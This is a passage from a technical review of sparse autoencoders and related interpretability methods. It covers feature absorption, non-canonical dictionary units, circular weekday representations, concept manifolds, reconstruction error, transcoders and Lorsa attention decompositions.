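Chanin and colleagues think this measure underestimates absorption, because it misses cases where several atoms absorb the feature together or the main atom is only weakened. It could also overcount, because about one random direction in nine would pass its similarity threshold of 0.025 in 2,304 dimensions. The measure omits the check they used for "short", in which they first removed the probe's direction.

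Absorption is worse than ordinary splitting because it is harder to notice and correct. In another Gemma dictionary, "starts with L" had split into one atom for upper-case and one for lower-case letters, and someone who finds both atoms can still detect every case. With absorption, the exceptions are scattered over atoms for individual words, and nobody can tell from the main atom's top examples that they exist. This matters most if someone relies on an atom to catch every instance of something, such as deceptive behaviour. The paper suggests several remedies, including penalties that take the hierarchy into account, but tests none of them.

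### No dictionary size gives the true units

Bricken and colleagues suggested that a large enough dictionary might contain a network's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where "atomic" means that no unit can be broken down further.

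One test of completeness adds single atoms from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the atom carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the atom duplicates something already there, so the reconstruction includes it twice. For GPT-2, atoms with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction. In a dictionary of 1,536 atoms, 657 (43%) fell below this threshold when compared with a dictionary of 768. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of about 0.3.

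Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, but large ones can merge independent features into single atoms. For example, if a network represents three colours and three shapes, six atoms are enough to describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. A larger dictionary can have nine atoms, one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active at a time. This lowers the sparsity penalty, so training favours the nine atoms even though colour and shape are independent.

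To see whether real atoms are combinations of this kind, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the atoms of the first. It represented 49,152 GPT-2 atoms using 2,304 "meta-atoms", with about four for each atom. The atom for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-atoms for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with E. Given only the descriptions of an atom's meta-atoms, GPT-4o-mini chose the right atom from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-atoms also closely resembled the atoms of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size.

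However, the meta-atoms explain only 55% of the variance in the atoms' directions. The rest of the Einstein direction could be specific to Einstein, in which case the atom is more than a combination of meta-atoms. The colour example also has a correct answer, the six separate atoms, which the larger dictionary misses. So the results are good evidence that making dictionaries larger doesn't lead to canonical units, but not good evidence that a network has none. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task.

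Unlike in sparse coding, keeping more components in SVD never changes the earlier ones. But this stability comes from requiring the directions to be orthogonal and ordered by singular value, so it isn't evidence that the components are the units the network uses.

### Days of the week on a circle

A feature may also need more than one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its axes separates it into independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. For example, latitude and longitude could be two independent features, and dog breeds could be separate features that never occur together. A circle can't be separated in either way, because the two coordinates of a point on it constrain each other and are usually both nonzero.

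Suppose a network places the seven days evenly around a circle, and all are equally common. As with the triangle, SVD then finds the plane containing the circle, but the choice of axes within that plane is arbitrary. A sparse autoencoder can use one atom for each day, which gives the sparsest possible code but doesn't show that the atoms belong together.

Engels and colleagues used both methods to find such features. They grouped atoms with similar directions, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and applied PCA to the results. In GPT-2, this gave circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century. The first principal component of a group usually measured how strongly the feature was present, so the circle appeared in the second and third. These three groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on an automatic score for irreducibility. Engels and colleagues found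 few other interpretable examples and don't know whether more exist.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29. The researchers moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the layer's whole activation vector.

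The plane from the autoencoder worked nearly as well as the circle fitted to labelled prompts at layer 8 of Mistral. With the autoencoder's plane, the new answer scored 2.01 higher than the old one on average, compared with 2.58 for the fitted circle. When both were applied at layer 6 without refitting, the autoencoder's plane still gave a difference of 2.32, while the fitted circle had almost no effect.

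### Seven states or a continuous ring?

Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation slightly towards Sunday, as if the circle represented time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the model uses only seven separate states. When they moved activations around the circle in equal steps at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the later layers' response changed little near each day and quickly between days.

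The model represented the time of day mostly outside the weekday plane, where 99.8% of the variation between hours lay in prompts that gave a clock time. Within the plane, the hour shifted the activation by at most about 6 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size to the hour's. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push along a direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

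Activations from ordinary text seemed to fill the gaps between days, mostly because the preceding words shifted the activations for all seven days together. Gupta and colleagues replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six, then subtracted the average activation of the seven versions from each one. This reduced the spread within each day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius, leaving seven distinct clusters.

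If they are right, having one atom per day is less of a failure than it seems, because the dictionary describes the states the model uses and the similarities between the atoms still contain the order of the days. But weekdays are a discrete concept, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts, such as colour, for future work. They also note that nobody fully understands why some regions of activation space are insensitive to small changes, so insensitivity may not be a reliable sign of a separate state.

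### Curves spread over many atoms

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied a wider range of concepts, including colour, temperature, age and years. They wrote prompts that varied one concept at a time, and PCA on Llama-3.1-8B's activations showed smooth curves and surfaces. A sparse autoencoder could represent such a curve with a small group of atoms that are always active together and change only in strength, or it could use different atoms for different parts of the curve.

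The five autoencoder designs tested did something in between. Adding atoms kept improving the reconstruction of a curve well after the atoms outnumbered the dimensions it occupied, so many atoms were partly redundant. When the curve represented calendar years, most autoencoders had some atoms for the last digit, each active for one year in every ten, and others for the decade. Looking at one of these atoms alone would not reveal that the model places years along a curve.

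Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this also explains why dictionaries differ between runs and why steering with a single atom often works badly. Many sets of atoms can cover the same curve, and pushing an activation along a single atom moves it off the curve. This is plausible, but the large PC1 effect that Delisle and Tan found doesn't require a curve.

PCA had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers had already chosen the concept and held most other things constant. On ordinary text, PCA would mix the curve with everything else that varies. It is therefore a good way to display a curve that someone already suspects exists, but a poor way to discover one.

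To discover curves without labels, Bhalla and colleagues looked for atoms whose activity is related. They recorded whether each atom i was active (s_i = 1) or inactive (s_i = −1) and fitted an Ising model, borrowed from physics, which gives each pattern of activity a probability proportional to

exp(sum over pairs of J_ij s_i s_j + sum over atoms of h_i s_i)

Here h_i accounts for how often atom i is active overall. J_ij is positive if atoms i and j tend to be active together and negative if they tend not to be. Either sign can mean that the atoms belong to the same curve. The sign can be negative in that case because atoms for different parts of a curve are rarely active at once.

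The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found one for measurement uncertainty in scientific texts, which nobody had looked for. In a test on three known concepts, it grouped the atoms better than grouping them by the similarity of their directions, as Engels and colleagues did in their search. But the test used only three atoms per concept, and Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround. They would prefer to replace the autoencoder with a model that treats curves as its basic units. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) proposes one candidate.

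### Structure in the reconstruction error

Sparse autoencoders leave part of every activation unexplained, and this error isn't just random noise. Delisle and Tan cite earlier work showing that much of it is linearly predictable from the activation itself. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) models the error as a sum of three parts:

error = features not yet learned + dense features + error introduced by the autoencoder

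Dense features are active on most tokens, so they violate sparse coding's assumption of sparsity. When the dictionary fails to learn a feature, the error this leaves is easy to predict from the activation. For example, if a network has three orthogonal features and the dictionary has atoms for only two, the error is the activation's component along the third, which is a linear function of the activation.

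The errors the autoencoder itself introduces are harder to predict. Suppose a JumpReLU sets every reading below 0.3 to zero. For feature strengths of 0, 0.2 and 1, the errors are 0, 0.2 and 0, which no straight line can fit. The paper therefore suggests that the predictable part of the error consists mostly of unlearned and dense features, and the rest mostly of errors the autoencoder introduces. The evidence comes from artificial data built from an autoencoder's own atoms plus noise. The noise was also slightly correlated with the introduced error, so the two parts were not fully separated.

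Predictable error alone doesn't show that a dictionary has missed interpretable features. If we keep the first k principal components, the error is the activation's projection onto the remaining ones, so we can always predict it perfectly from the activation. For a sparse autoencoder, predictable error is a reason to look for more structure, but identifying what the predictable part is takes further work.

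A larger dictionary can reduce the error by learning more features, and a better encoder can reduce the mistakes the autoencoder introduces, but dense features need separate treatment. When Delisle and Tan handled PC1 separately, the error outside it fell only slightly in most models, so most of that error has other causes.

Some researchers, including Chanin and colleagues, add the reconstruction error back when they test atoms. This keeps the model's behaviour intact, so removing an atom shows the effect of that atom and not of a poor reconstruction. However, the model can then use information in the error that no atom describes.

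### Information the network stores and information it uses

Even a perfect description of the activations may not explain what the network does with them. Suppose an activation has two independent components, with variances of 100 and 1, and the next layer uses only the second. PC1 is the first component and explains 99% of the variance, but removing it doesn't change the output. Reconstructing the first component accurately can also reduce a sparse autoencoder's training loss more than reconstructing the second, because the loss doesn't depend on what the next layer uses.

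The weekday circles show that a model can represent something without using it well. GPT-2 also has a weekday circle, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Feucht and others showing that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle for the calculation. The intervention by Engels and colleagues is therefore important evidence about whether a model uses its circle, although replacing everything outside the plane with an average leaves the model fewer other ways to reach the answer.

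One remedy is to train a sparse model to imitate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. Transcoders do this for MLP layers, and Korznikov and colleagues found that transcoders recovered the known neurons of a small sparse transformer better than autoencoders did. The model uses these neurons in its computation. For a story about a hungry character looking for "something to", 11 neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of the model's probability of "eat" as the next word, and zeroing them cut that probability to about a fifth.

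The transcoder still outperformed the autoencoder when Korznikov and colleagues allowed four active atoms instead of the correct eight, so its form no longer exactly matched the layer's. Its mean max cosine similarity with the neurons' output vectors was 0.661, compared with 0.378 for the autoencoder. This is fairly strong evidence that imitating the layer's computation helps, at least in a model this small.

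In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a similar replacement for attention layers, called Lorsa. It has thousands of small heads. Each head reads one direction and writes one direction, and only a few are active for each token. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 of these heads replace the 12 in each layer, with 64 active at a time.

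About a quarter of the small heads correspond to work that the original model spreads over several heads. SVD of a single OV matrix can't find these small heads, because each matrix contains only part of the work. In Llama-3.1-8B, three small heads together identify the first number in "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that all three respond to.

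Lorsa's heads were about as interpretable as the atoms of sparse autoencoders, scoring higher in 6 of 24 comparisons, lower in 3 and about the same in 15. However, networks with random weights can also get good interpretability scores. Lorsa also has eight times as many parameters as the attention layers it replaces, so it might produce the same output in a different way.

Transcoders and Lorsa are still trained to reproduce a layer's full output, whether or not later layers use it. The mask that Ahmad and colleagues trained on singular directions does select them by their effect on the model's predictions, but only for one task at a time and only from the directions SVD has already produced.
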